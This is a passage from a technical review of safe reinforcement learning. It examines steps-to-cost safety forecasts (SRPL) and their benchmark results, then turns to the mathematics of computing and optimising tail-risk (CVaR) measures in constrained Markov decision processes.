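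The policy then receives the state and all the bin probabilities. CSC would reject an action above a risk threshold, but in SRPL the policy learns from reward and cost whether to brake, turn or carry on in response to a forecast. The forecast is for a state rather than a particular action, so it could not be used to filter actions directly.

Adding the remaining budget to the state gives the agent information about the past that its sensors may not provide. By contrast, the model computes the steps-to-cost forecast from the current state, so a large enough policy network could compute the same forecast itself. SRPL therefore does not enlarge the set of possible policies, and any benefit has to come from making a good policy easier to learn.

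### Results with and without the forecast

Mani and colleagues added the forecast to four algorithms and compared each with its original version over five random seeds. Besides CPO, they used TRPO-PID, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier more smoothly than the basic update; SauteRL, which includes the remaining budget in the state; and CRPO, which alternates between raising reward and lowering cost. The tasks were turning a pen without dropping it, driving in simulated traffic, and the Safety Gym tasks PointGoal1 and PointButton1. The table shows three of these tasks, with the original algorithm before each arrow and the SRPL version after it.

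| Algorithm | Pen: failures in training | Driving: success rate | Driving: total cost in training | PointGoal1: reward | PointGoal1: cost per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,667 → 4,797 | 0.088 → 0.47 | 2,715 → 1,997 | 6.25 → 11.63 | 16.1 → 14.9 |
| TRPO-PID | 6,629 → 5,311 | 0.076 → 0.12 | 2,471 → 2,001 | 2.96 → 7.31 | 10.9 → 10.7 |
| SauteRL | 9,100 → 6,316 | 0.08 → 0.15 | 10,170 → 8,682 | 3.63 → 4.46 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
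| CRPO | 5,752 → 4,626 | 0.22 → 0.53 | 2,966 → 2,889 | 7.49 → 10.49 | 15.8 → 15.1 |

With SRPL, average performance rose and average cost or failures fell in all 16 combinations of task and algorithm, including those on PointButton1. That consistency is the best evidence for SRPL, but the safety gains vary a lot. The number of pen drops fell by 20% to 31%, while cost in the two Safety Gym tasks fell by only about 2% to 7%. Averaged over training, every agent in those two tasks exceeded the cost budget of 10 per episode, although the final policies may have done better.

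The average success rates on the driving task are uncertain because results varied widely between runs. CPO with the forecast succeeded in 47% of episodes on average, with a spread of 34 percentage points between runs. TRPO-PID with the forecast averaged 12% with a spread of 29 points, so most of its runs probably almost never succeeded. The original algorithms were also weak baselines. Mani and colleagues had trouble training them on this task with the default settings and had to limit the size of each policy update.

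The pen task is the most interesting one for the dispute over representations. A drop ends the useful part of the episode and incurs a cost of at most 1, so by the Bernoulli argument a distributional critic would add nothing. Predicting when the drop will happen can still distinguish a pen that is slipping now from one that may slip later.

SRPL also sped up learning for CSC, so an agent can use the forecast while also filtering its actions. The results were more mixed on three simulated walking and running robots. On the four-legged Ant, adding the forecast to CRPO reduced falls and left reward about the same, while adding it to CPO raised reward and reduced falls only slightly. Mani and colleagues also varied how strictly the algorithms penalised failure on Ant and the pen task, and found that SRPL offered a better trade-off between failures and performance.

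### Moving the forecast to another task

The labels do not depend on the reward, so one model might serve several tasks. Mani and colleagues trained a model on PointButton1, where the robot must press the right button and avoid wrong buttons, hazards and moving objects, and used it on PointGoal1. They first had to give both tasks the same kind of observation, a scan of the distance and type of the nearest object in each direction.

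The transferred model helped a policy starting from scratch learn faster than plain CPO, even without further training of the model. The policy's final performance was lower than with a model trained on PointGoal1 from the start, because the two tasks have different dangers in different places. Training the transferred model further on PointGoal1 closed this gap, and the agent met the cost limit sooner. The model also helped when the policy came from PointButton1, and when the new task had a different cost limit.

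This is good evidence that a timing forecast can transfer. No agent in the comparison received a transferred scalar critic, so the comparison provides no evidence that a forecast transfers better than a scalar.

### Richer sensors

The forecast should help more when raw observations are hard to interpret. Mani and colleagues tested this on PointGoal1 by replacing the distance scan with images from a depth or colour camera. The table again shows CPO before and after adding the forecast. The percentages in the fourth column are calculated from the costs in the third, and the last column gives the percentages printed in the paper.

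| Sensor | Reward | Cost per 1,000 steps | Change in cost | Printed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance scan | 6.45 → 11.63 | 16.1 → 14.9 | −7.5% | −19.67% |
| Depth camera | 3.78 → 9.44 | 19.1 → 16.6 | −13.1% | −27.47% |
| Colour camera | 2.54 → 8.13 | 20.0 → 17.0 | −15.0% | −30.01% |

The printed percentages seem to be changes in the excess over the budget of 10. With the distance scan, for example, the excess fell from 6.1 to 4.9, a drop of 19.67%. That is a reasonable measure, but the paper labels it as the change in cost rate, which makes the reduction look at least twice as large as it was.

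The pattern still holds after the correction. Reward rose by about 80% with the scan, 150% with the depth camera and 220% with the colour camera, and the reduction in cost grew in the same order. With the depth camera, the agent with the forecast earned more reward than plain CPO did with the scan, at a slightly higher cost.

### Mixed results on recorded traffic

Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, tested SRPL on scenes from two real-world driving datasets, Waymo Open Motion and NuPlan. A simulator replayed the scenes with other vehicles that reacted to the agent. They trained five algorithms with and without the forecast, and tested each on 1,000 new scenes per dataset.

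Mean cost fell in seven of the ten comparisons and rose in three. The success rate rose in six and fell in four. Only four comparisons improved on both measures. P3O, whose training objective includes a penalty for breaking the constraint, was the one algorithm that did so on both collections. On NuPlan, TRPO-PID's success rate rose from 52% to 71%, but its mean cost more than doubled, from 2.49 to 5.17. OnCRPO, a relative of CRPO, got worse on both measures there, with its success rate falling from 92% to 74% and its mean cost rising from 1.56 to 3.52.

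These results are much less consistent than the original ones. Keswani and Bhattacharyya conclude that the benefit depends on the algorithm and the data. They also report that SRPL made agents more robust to sensor noise and helped them on the collection they had not trained on. Their model takes 52 milliseconds per forecast, which they consider a minimal overhead, but that is about half of the time between updates for a car that updates its controls ten times a second.

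### What the central ablation shows

SRPL's extra input differs from an ordinary safety critic in more than one way, so better results with SRPL do not establish that a distribution works better than a scalar. Mani and colleagues therefore compared three kinds of extra input for CPO. One was a scalar, the expected likelihood of reaching an unsafe state under the current policy, as in CSC. The other two were steps-to-cost distributions, one trained on the current policy's episodes and the other on episodes from a mixture of past policies.

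| Extra input | Data from the current policy | Data from mixed past policies |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | No improvement | Not tested |
| Steps-to-cost distribution | Improvement | Largest improvement |

The left column is the fairest test of the expressiveness claim because both inputs describe the current policy, and the distribution did better there. But Mani and colleagues say the scalar failed because CPO's cost critic already contains the same information. If so, the scalar might have helped an algorithm without a cost critic. The distance to water on the island was also a scalar, and it helped DQN a great deal.

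The bottom row shows a separate benefit of mixed data. Mani and colleagues suggest that such data cover more of the state space and that the resulting forecast changes less when the policy changes, neither of which requires predicting a distribution. The full SRPL model's margin over the scalar combines the effects of the representation and the data, and separating them would require the result missing from the empty cell.

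### A distribution made of scalar estimates

The difference between the two representations is also smaller than the word "distribution" suggests. If T is the number of steps to the next unsafe state, the probability of a given bin is

$$p_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{T \text{ falls in bin } i\}\right]$$

where the indicator **1** is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Each bin is therefore an expected value, just like the output of a scalar critic. Write $F_k(s)$ for the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps. It has its own Bellman equation,

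$$F_k(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[I(s') + (1 - I(s'))\,F_{k-1}(s')\right], \qquad F_0(s) = 0$$

where I(s′) is 1 if the next state is unsafe and 0 otherwise. This is SQRL's equation with a countdown in place of the discount. The bin for steps 9 to 12 has the probability $F_{12} - F_8$. A model with 20 bins thus contains the same information as 19 scalar critics with different horizons, since the last bin is whatever remains of the total probability.

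The usual discounted failure critic is a weighted sum over the same distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T] = \sum_t \gamma^t\,\Pr(T = t)$$

Many different forecasts give the same sum, so a failure that is certain to happen in 20 steps can score the same as a 37.7% risk of failure on the next step. SRPL would put all the probability for the first case in its fifth bin. For the second, it would put 0.377 in the first bin and 0.623 in the last.

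Mani and colleagues are right that one discounted number cannot describe when failure will happen, but several can. If failure can happen only at n known times, n critics with different discount factors are enough to recover the probability of failure at each time. The steps-to-cost model is a convenient way to learn many related scalars in one network.

### Single numbers that also help the agent learn

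No published experiment fills the empty cell exactly, but two other methods come close. Cen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility Consistent Representation Learning for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a scalar that they call the feasibility score, defined as the expected maximum discounted cost:

$$F(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_t \gamma^t c_t\right]$$

When every cost is 0 or 1, the maximum comes from the first unsafe step, so the feasibility score equals $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$, with T counted from the current step. This equals SQRL's discounted failure probability, but the agent uses it differently. An encoder network turns the state into features, and training adjusts the encoder so that a second network can predict the score from them. The features must also make the next state's features predictable. The policy then receives the original state and the features, but not the score.

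Cen and colleagues chose this score because total cost is hard to learn when costs are rare. They prove that, along any recorded path, the score changes no more from step to step on average than the discounted total cost does. Suppose a robot approaches a hazard and spends ten steps inside. With γ = 0.99, the score rises to 1 as the robot arrives, while the discounted total rises to 9.56. The score is therefore smoother partly because its scale is smaller. But when they plotted both quantities on a rescaled axis, the estimates of the score were still less noisy than those of the total.

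In an ablation with a cost budget of 10, removing the feasibility score from training cut reward on PointGoal2 from 12.7 to 7.1, with almost no change in cost. On PointButton1, reward fell from 10.7 to 9.0, within the variation between runs. These agents learned from stored experience gathered by many versions of the policy, so the PointGoal2 result shows that a scalar learned from mixed data can be very useful. The comparison with SRPL is not exact because the base algorithm was different and the network predicted the score as probabilities over a set of possible values, a technique from distributional reinforcement learning.

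The choice of scalar mattered too. A version that learned to predict expected cost instead, with everything else unchanged, earned less reward, especially on tasks where the budget was hard to meet.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, use a single number for agents that learn to reach goals. Their baseline learned which future positions were reachable but ignored how soon the agent would fail afterwards, so it might reach a goal at full speed and then crash. Their correction is the survival mass:

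$$Z(s,a) = \sum_{h=1}^{\infty}(1-\gamma)\gamma^{h-1}\,\Pr(T > h)$$

The survival mass Z is the probability of surviving past a randomly chosen horizon, with nearer horizons more likely. It does not distinguish a certain failure in 20 steps from an 83% chance of failing on the next step with no danger after that, since both give Z ≈ 0.17 at γ = 0.99. Even so, the corrected agents spent at least as much time at the goal as the baseline on all 12 tasks, with clear gains on nine. The survival mass also comes from stored experience, but the baseline in this comparison ignored failure, and a full forecast of when failure will happen might have done better still.

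Some of SRPL's benefit may come from better features in general rather than from predicting failure. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) compares a Lagrangian agent that uses raw sensor readings with one that uses a learned representation of the environment. The representation raised reward and lowered cost on all three reported Safety Gym tasks. To rule out this explanation, an SRPL experiment would need a control agent whose extra features do not predict failure.

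### Dangers beyond the horizon

Mani and colleagues acknowledge that SRPL can miss distant dangers. Suppose a robot enters a one-way corridor that leads to a pit 100 steps later. The robot can no longer avoid the fall, but with a horizon of 80 steps, the entrance still belongs in the safe bin.

Control theorists avoid this error by separating states that are safe now from states that can stay safe. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) calls a state feasible only if the policy, starting from that state, will never violate the constraint. *FAITH* (2026) defines feasibility by the worst harm that the best available policy would incur over an unlimited future. Under either definition, the entrance to the corridor is infeasible, however long the corridor is. But both papers assume a deterministic environment, and *FAITH* also needs a measure of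 harm for every state.

A longer horizon would solve the corridor problem, but it did not always help in practice. In the driving task, results stopped improving at a horizon of about 50 steps and then got slightly worse, perhaps because the forecast had more bins. Smaller bins gave better results. Even at 40 steps, SRPL's forecast covers a much longer period than SQRL's heavily discounted critic.

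### Severity and unfinished episodes

The forecast also stops at the first unsafe state, so it is the same for a brief touch at the edge of a hazard as for 50 steps inside it. Mani and colleagues acknowledge that SRPL does not consider degrees of safety. An agent with a budget of 25 hazard steps needs a separate estimate of how much cost will follow. Some methods include severity in the cost signal. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a continuous cost so its critic can distinguish slight violations from severe ones.

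When an episode ends without a failure, SRPL labels all its states as safe for the full horizon, including the last one, even though nobody observed what would have happened next. Statisticians call data cut off in this way right-censored. *X-CAL* (2021) gives the example of a patient who leaves a medical study before developing the disease, so the researchers know only that it had not appeared by then.

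The error depends on the length of the episode. Suppose the robot is equally likely to visit a state at any time, and any failure is equally likely to occur at each step within the horizon. With 1,000-step episodes and a horizon of 80, the episode ends before the full horizon has passed for 8% of visits, and on average half of the failures that would follow those visits go unrecorded. The model therefore underestimates the risk by about 4%. With 100-step episodes and a horizon of 40, the underestimate is about 20%.

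Discarding the unfinished cases would not solve the problem, since *X-CAL* points out that this also biases the estimated failure times. A standard correction uses only what the data show. If the robot was safe for c steps before the episode ended, the loss becomes

$$L = -\ln \sum_{t > c} p_t(s)$$

where $p_t$ is the predicted probability for step t, and the sum includes the probability of no failure within the horizon. The model then gets credit for predicting any failure time after c, not only for predicting safety.

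Neither SRPL nor its follow-up on traffic data makes this correction. Keswani and Bhattacharyya also put failures in the last few steps of the horizon into the same bin as safe outcomes. Li and colleagues likewise count reaching the time limit as survival. At 50 steps before the limit, about 60% of their randomly chosen horizons extend past the end of the episode, and the agent learns to treat each one as a success unless it fails before the episode ends.

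## Whether tail risk can be computed one step at a time

SRPL can label the states in an episode only after the episode ends. A critic of expected cost can learn from single steps, because the expected cost at one state follows exactly from the expected costs at the next states. The CVaR at one state can't be computed from the CVaRs at the next states in this way, which is the main technical obstacle to training an agent on tail risk.

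### The same inputs with different tails

Suppose a state leads to A or B with equal probability and no immediate cost. B always costs 60. In one version of the problem, A costs 0 or 100 with equal probability. In another, A always costs 100.

The expected cost at the start is the average of the expected costs at A and B, which is (50 + 60)/2 = 55 in the first version and (100 + 60)/2 = 80 in the second. This works for any distributions, because the probability-weighted average of the averages is the overall average.

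CVaR at α = 0.5 is the average of the worst half of outcomes. In the first version, the total is 100 with probability 0.25, 60 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The worst half is all of the 100s and half of the 60s, so the CVaR is 80. In the second version, half of the outcomes are 100, so the CVaR is 100. But the CVaR at A is 100 in both versions, and the CVaR at B is 60 in both. No formula that uses only these two numbers and the transition probabilities can return 80 in one case and 100 in the other. The same problem arises at α = 0.1 if A's cost of 100 has a probability of 0.1 in the first version.

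The missing information is how much of the tail comes from each state. In the first version, A and B contribute equally, and in the second, the whole tail comes from A.

### Which statistics have an exact rule

Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) generalized this question in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. They call a set of statistics Bellman closed if one formula, valid in every environment, computes their values at a state exactly from the immediate reward, the discount factor and the values of the same statistics at the next states. The mean is Bellman closed by itself, but CVaR at α = 0.5 is not, as the example with A and B shows.

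The first K moments, which are the averages of C, C² and so on up to C^K, are also Bellman closed. For the second moment, expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}[C^2] = \mathbb{E}\left[c^2 + 2\gamma c\,C' + \gamma^2 C'^2\right]$$

where c is the immediate cost and C′ is the total cost from the next state on. The right-hand side needs only the first two moments of C′. The mean and variance together are Bellman closed for the same reason, which is why WCSAC's Gaussian critic has an exact equation for the variance, even though the CVaR it derives from that variance is only approximate.

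Rowland and colleagues proved that, among statistics of the form 𝔼[h(C)] for a fixed function h, moments are essentially the only finite sets that can be computed one step at a time. An immediate cost c shifts the distribution, so the critic must compute the average of h(c + γC′) from the averages it already stores, for every c. A finite set of functions can be closed under such shifts only if it is built from polynomials, exponentials and products of the two. Discounting rules out the exponentials because it changes their exponents. Without discounting, exponentials also work, since for a fixed c the average of e^{βC} at one state is e^{βc} times its average at the next.

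A critic that stores probabilities on a fixed grid is not Bellman closed. On the earlier grid, with points 5 apart, a certain cost of 7 becomes 60% on 5 and 40% on 10. If the step before costs 3, the true total is 10, which is on the grid. But the first split lost the fact that the cost was certain, so the critic adds 3 to both stored values and splits them again, which leaves 24% on 5, 52% on 10 and 24% on 15.

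Quantiles can't be computed one step at a time either. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for the median, restated here in terms of cost. State A costs 100 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, and state B costs k with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The medians are 100 at A and 0 at B. If the start leads to A or B with equal probability, the total cost is 0 with probability 0.4, k with probability 0.2 and 100 with probability 0.4. The median at the start is therefore k, which can be any number between 0 and 100 without changing the medians at A and B.

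Rowland and colleagues had already given a counterexample to computing quantiles one step at a time. It compares two sets of distributions that have identical quantiles at the next states but different quantiles at the start, so no update rule, linear or not, can compute the starting quantiles from those at the next states. Cho and colleagues' objection that the counterexample assumes a linear update rule therefore seems mistaken.

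The newer paper also makes the stronger claim that adding any finite number of other statistics to the critic would not make quantiles Bellman closed. Changing the probabilities at A can make the median at the start equal any of the possible costs at B, so the stored statistics would have to record all of those costs, however many there are. The proof assumes that the statistics are reasonably well behaved, because a single number with infinitely many digits could encode a whole distribution, though no neural network could learn from such a code.

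### Maximum, minimum and the problem of sampling

Cho and colleagues also point out that the maximum and minimum are Bellman closed, although neither has the form 𝔼[h(C)]. The largest possible cost at a state is the immediate cost plus the largest possible cost at the worst next state. CVaR equals the mean at one end of its range and the maximum at the other, so it has an exact one-step rule at both ends but not in between.

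An exact rule for the maximum has limited use because the agent sees only the next states it happens to reach, which may not include every possible one. If a disastrous next state has a probability of 1%, ten samples will miss it about 90% of the time, and the estimated maximum will then be too low. Cho and colleagues call a set of statistics Bellman unbiased if an agent can estimate it without systematic error from a fixed number of sampled next states.

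| What the critic stores | Exact rule between states? | Unbiased from samples? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, or the first K moments | Yes | Yes |
| Mean and variance | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum or minimum | Yes | No |
| Probabilities on a fixed grid | No | Yes |
| Quantiles, including the median | No | No |

With discounting, only moments and statistics equivalent to them, such as the mean and variance, have both properties.

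### How large the errors can be

Without an exact rule, a critic can still give useful approximations. Rowland and colleagues proved that the average error across the stored statistics shrinks as their number K grows. For quantiles with costs of at most 1 per step, the bound is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{2(5-2\gamma)}{(1-\gamma)^2 K}$$

With γ = 0.99 and 32 quantiles, this bound is about 1,900, while the discounted total can never exceed 100. It would take about 60,000 quantiles to bring the bound down to 1. For 51 grid points, the corresponding bound is 0.99, on statistics that can only range from 0 to 1. These are worst cases, and Rowland and colleagues say that the learned distributions are often accurate in practice. But they also note that it is generally impossible to keep the error low on every statistic. The bounds limit only the average error across all the statistics, and a safety critic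 depends mostly on the few in the tail.

The way a critic updates its statistics also matters. Rowland and colleagues tested this with expectiles, which resemble quantiles but also depend on how large the outcomes are. Treating the stored expectiles as possible outcomes made the learned distribution shrink towards a single value. When the algorithm instead constructed a distribution with those expectiles, updated it, and calculated the new expectiles from it, the estimates stayed much closer to the truth.

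### Choosing actions is harder than evaluating them

Bellman closedness concerns a fixed policy. Even when a critic can evaluate a statistic exactly, an agent may not be able to optimise it by choosing the best action at each state separately.

Variance is an example. Suppose again that a state leads with equal probability to A or B, and that B always costs 60. At A, the agent can accept a certain cost of 0, or a cost of 50 or 70 with equal probability. If the designer wants to minimize the variance of the total cost, the certain cost looks better at A, since its variance is 0 and the other option's is 100. But measured from the start, the certain cost makes the total 0 or 60, with a variance of 900, while the other option makes it 50, 60 or 70, with a variance of 50.

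Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) prove in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that, for fixed-length episodes without discounting, only generalised means can be optimised exactly one state at a time, even if the agent learns full distributions. A generalised mean applies a function to each outcome, averages the results and then applies the function's inverse. Learning distributions does let an agent evaluate other objectives approximately.

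According to Cho and colleagues, these generalised means are the entropic risks, (1/β) ln 𝔼[e^{βC}], and the proof assumes a linearity that not every objective has. The entropic risk works because the agent can ignore its past costs. A past cost of 24, for example, multiplies every option's average of e^{βC} by the same factor, e^{24β}, so the ranking of the options does not change. With CVaR, past costs can change which action is best.

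### A decomposition that fails for choosing actions

There is an exact way to compute the CVaR of a fixed policy step by step, but it requires the CVaR of each next state at many risk levels. Let $p_s$ be the probability of reaching next state s, and let $\zeta_s$ be the share of the tail that comes from it. Then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_{\zeta} \sum_s \zeta_s\, \text{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(C \mid s)$$

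where the shares add up to 1 and no share can exceed $p_s/\alpha$. In the first version of the opening example, the maximum is at equal shares, which gives 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80. In the second, A's share is 1 and the result is 100.

The 2015 paper *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* also used this formula to choose actions. It added the current risk level, αζ/p, to the agent's state and picked the best action for each combination of state and level. The method seemed attractive because a risk level always lies between 0 and 1 and one calculation appeared to give the best policy for every starting α. Many later papers adopted it, and others applied it to problems such as motion planning for automated vehicles.

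Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that computing tail risk one step at a time can give the wrong answer. Their example has one decision, and the costs given here are 100 minus its rewards. In half of all episodes, the robot starts where it always incurs a cost of 90. In the other half, it starts at a junction and chooses between a guaranteed cost of 100 and a gamble that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise.

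At α = 0.5, always taking the sure cost gives a CVaR of 100, because the worst half of episodes are those that start at the junction. With the gamble, the worst half consists of the 20% of episodes that cost 150 and another 30% that cost 90, so the CVaR is 114. The lowest possible CVaR is therefore 100.

The table gives the value of the sum in the formula for three values of the junction's share of the tail.

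| Junction's share of the tail | Gamble | Sure cost | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 114 | 94 | 94 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 1 | 60 | 100 | 60 |

For a fixed policy, the true CVaR is the largest value in its column, which is 114 for the gamble and 100 for the sure cost. The decomposition instead takes the lower value in each row and then the largest of those, which gives 96, a value no policy achieves. The calculation lets the agent pick its action after learning how the tail is divided, but the division depends on the action. At a share of 0.6 the two actions tie, so the algorithm might return the gamble and report its CVaR as 96 instead of 114.

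Using more finely spaced risk levels does not remove the error. Godbout and Durand (2025) proved in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that, in terms of cost, the calculated value can understate the true CVaR of the policy it describes but never overstate it, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. If the policy ignores the risk level, the calculation is exact.

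Value at risk, the cost at which the tail begins, does not have this problem. Hau and colleagues give an exact decomposition for it that also works for choosing actions. Their formula minimizes over both the agent's actions and the ways of dividing the tail, so the order of the two minimizations makes no difference. However, value at risk does not measure how bad the outcomes in the tail are.

### No single policy for every risk level

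Godbout and Durand also proved that some problems have no single policy that is optimal for every starting α, so no algorithm can find one. The junction example contains the kind of conflict that rules out such a policy.

At a starting α of 0.3, the sure cost is best. The worst 30% of episodes all start at the junction, where they make up 60% of visits, so the risk level there is 0.6. At a starting α of 0.8, the gamble is best. The worst 80% of episodes include all those that start elsewhere and 60% of those that start at the junction, so the risk level there is again 0.6. A policy that depends only on the place and the risk level therefore can't make the best choice in both cases.

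Godbout and Durand give an example with three actions in which starting risk levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a risk level of 0.5 at the same state, but each requires a different action there. They recommend training separate policies for the risk levels that matter in an application.

### Adding the cost so far to the state

An older approach avoids both problems. Hau and colleagues credit it to several papers, including Bäuerle and Ott's *Markov decision processes with average-value-at-risk criteria* (2011), and confirm that the failure does not affect it. It starts from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which CVaR is the minimum over ν of ν plus 1/α times the expected cost beyond ν. For a fixed ν, the agent can minimise that expected cost one step at a time if it knows how much it has already spent. Let x be ν minus the cost so far, and let W(s,x) be the lowest achievable expected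 cost beyond ν. Without discounting,

$$W(s,x) = \min_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[W(s',\, x-c)\bigr]$$

and at the end of the episode W is max(−x, 0). This is an ordinary Bellman equation on a larger state. The best CVaR is then the minimum over ν of ν + 𝔼[W(s₀,ν)]/α, where s₀ is the starting state. The designer minimises over ν and the agent minimises over policies, so the order does not matter. The failed decomposition had a maximum and a minimum in the wrong order.

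With ν = 90 in the junction example, the gamble exceeds ν by 60 with probability 0.4, an expected excess of 24. The sure cost exceeds ν by only 10, so the agent takes it. Half of the episodes start at the junction, so the average excess is 5, and the CVaR at α = 0.5 is 90 + 5/0.5 = 100. No other value of ν gives a lower result.

Including x in the state also resolves the conflict between risk levels. At α = 0.3, the best ν is 100, and the agent reaches the junction with x = 100. At α = 0.8, the best ν is 0, and it arrives with x = 0. These are different states, so one policy can choose the sure cost in the first and the gamble in the second.

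Godbout and Durand describe this approach as finding the best policy for one starting α at a time. That is true if the designer fixes ν, but the equation for W does not contain α, so a complete solution for all values of x would work for every α, each with its own ν. Such a solution is hard to compute because x can take any value over a wide range. Hau and colleagues note that many researchers have considered the method inefficient for this reason. In Safety Gym, however, the cost so far is a whole number of hazard steps, from 0 to 1,000.

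### Why 24 out of 25 is different from none

Suppose the robot is near the end of an episode with a cost budget of 25. It can take a shortcut, which incurs a cost of 20 with probability 0.1 and otherwise none, or a detour, which always incurs a cost of 1. The shortcut earns more reward. Its expected cost is 2, compared with 1 for the detour, regardless of how much cost the robot has already accumulated.

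A robot that has accumulated no cost can safely take the shortcut, because even the bad outcome brings its total to only 20. A robot that has already accumulated 24 has a 10% chance of reaching 44 on the shortcut, which exceeds the budget by 19, while the detour would bring it to exactly 25. The designer would want the first robot to take the shortcut and the second to take the detour. If the state does not include the accumulated cost, both robots are in the same state and the policy must treat them alike.

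A robot that has accumulated more cost should sometimes be less cautious. Suppose ν = 25 and the robot must choose between the shortcut and a detour with a certain cost of 3. If it has already accumulated a cost of 30, it is past the threshold and every further hazard step adds equally to the excess, so it should minimise expected cost by taking the shortcut. If it has accumulated 22, it should take the detour, because it would end at exactly 25, while the shortcut could take it to 42.

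### Sauté RL: a budget the agent can see

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, use the same idea for a stricter constraint. They want the agent to stay within the budget with probability 1, since an aircraft that lands safely 99% of the time is not safe enough. The method adds the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d and changes with each step's cost:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}$$

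Without discounting, this is ordinary subtraction. With a discount, z grows during steps without cost, because later costs count for less. At γ = 0.99, a budget of 25 grows to about 68 after 100 such steps. The discounted constraint is therefore much looser than a limit of 25 hazard steps over the episode.

Once z falls below zero, Sauté RL replaces the task's score with a large penalty n at every step. An infinite penalty would express the constraint exactly, but algorithms can't train with one. Sootla and colleagues prove that for any finite n the enlarged problem has an ordinary Bellman equation, and that its values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows. They assume mild conditions, such as bounded scores and transitions that vary continuously.

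With a finite penalty, a small enough risk can be worth taking. Suppose a shortcut saves the agent 10 points but has a 0.1% chance of exhausting the budget with 100 steps left, and the penalty is n for each remaining step. The expected penalty is 0.001 × 100 × n, or 0.1n, so the agent will take the shortcut unless n is above 100. The agent is nearly certain to satisfy the constraint only if n is large compared with what it can gain from breaking it.

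The penalty also depends on how long the robot is over budget, not how far over it is. A robot that reaches a cost of 26 early in the episode and then avoids every hazard receives a larger penalty than one that drives into a hazard near the end and finishes at 40. An agent that minimises the expected cost beyond ν would prefer the first outcome.

Sootla and colleagues implement the method as a change to the environment, so it can be combined with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm. They tried it with five, including PPO and SAC. The budget is only the starting value of z, so a policy trained with one budget can work with others, and training with random budgets prepares it for a range of them. But the larger state can make learning harder, and in Mani and colleagues' experiments SauteRL dropped the pen more often than the three other algorithms.

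### What a CVaR penalty at each state optimises

WCSAC and similar agents do not track past cost. At each state, the critic estimates the CVaR of the cost still to come, and the policy learns to lower it, taking the agent's later behaviour as given. An agent can do this consistently at every state and still not minimise the CVaR of the whole episode's cost.

In the junction example at α = 0.7, a robot that considers only costs from the junction onward calculates a CVaR of 0.4 × 150/0.7 ≈ 86 for the gamble and 100 for the sure cost, so it gambles. Over whole episodes, the gamble is worse, with a CVaR of about 107 compared with about 97 for the sure cost. At the junction, the worst 70% of the gamble's outcomes include some that are cost-free, which lowers its CVaR. Over whole episodes, those that cost 90 take the place of these cost-free outcomes in the worst 70%.

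Agents can combine the CVaRs of different states in more than one way. WCSAC's multiplier compares the budget with the average CVaR over stored states. A nested CVaR instead takes the CVaR of the next states' CVaRs and repeats this at every step. It has an exact Bellman equation, but it does not measure the CVaR of the total cost. The table applies both methods to the opening example at α = 0.5.

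| Measure | A costs 0 or 100 | A always costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR of the whole episode | 80 | 100 |
| Average of the CVaRs at A and B | 80 | 80 |
| Nested CVaR | 100 | 100 |

The average doesn't reflect the larger tail in the second version, a weakness already seen in SDPO and WCSAC. The nested CVaR can be too low or too high. If A costs 100 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing, and B always costs 50, the CVaR at α = 0.5 is 50 at both A and B. The nested CVaR is therefore also 50, but the CVaR of the whole episode is 62.5. In other cases the nested CVaR is far too high. Suppose a cost of 1 occurs only if the robot skids at three corners in a row, each with probability 0.1. The cost has a probability of 0.001, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.01. The nested CVaR is 1, because it is computed from the worst 10% of outcomes at every corner.

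*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* proposes adjusting a Lagrange multiplier during training based on the CVaR of completed episodes, which can correct part of the mismatch. But the multiplier still scales an estimate that leaves out past cost, so the robot that has used 24 of its 25 allowed hazard steps becomes no more cautious than the one that has used none.

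## Telling chance apart from lack of knowledge

Even an exact rule for computing tail risk needs correct probabilities, which an agent has to estimate from its recorded steps. Suppose a robot has taken a familiar corner 1,000 times and failed 50 of those times, and has taken a new corner 20 times and failed once. The estimated failure rate is 5% at both, but the 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 7% at the familiar corner and about 0.1% to 25% at the new one.

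A distributional critic that fits these records perfectly predicts the same distribution for both corners, with a 0.05 probability of failure. If a failure counts as 1, the standard deviation of the outcome, which reflects aleatoric uncertainty, is √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.22 in both cases. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the 5% estimate itself. The standard error of that estimate after n visits is 0.22/√n, which is 0.7 percentage points at the familiar corner and 4.9 at the new one. The agent cannot recover this difference from the predicted distribution, which does not contain n.

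The two kinds of uncertainty add up. If θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, then

$$\text{Var}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{Var}(C \mid \theta)\bigr] + \text{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[C \mid \theta]\bigr)$$

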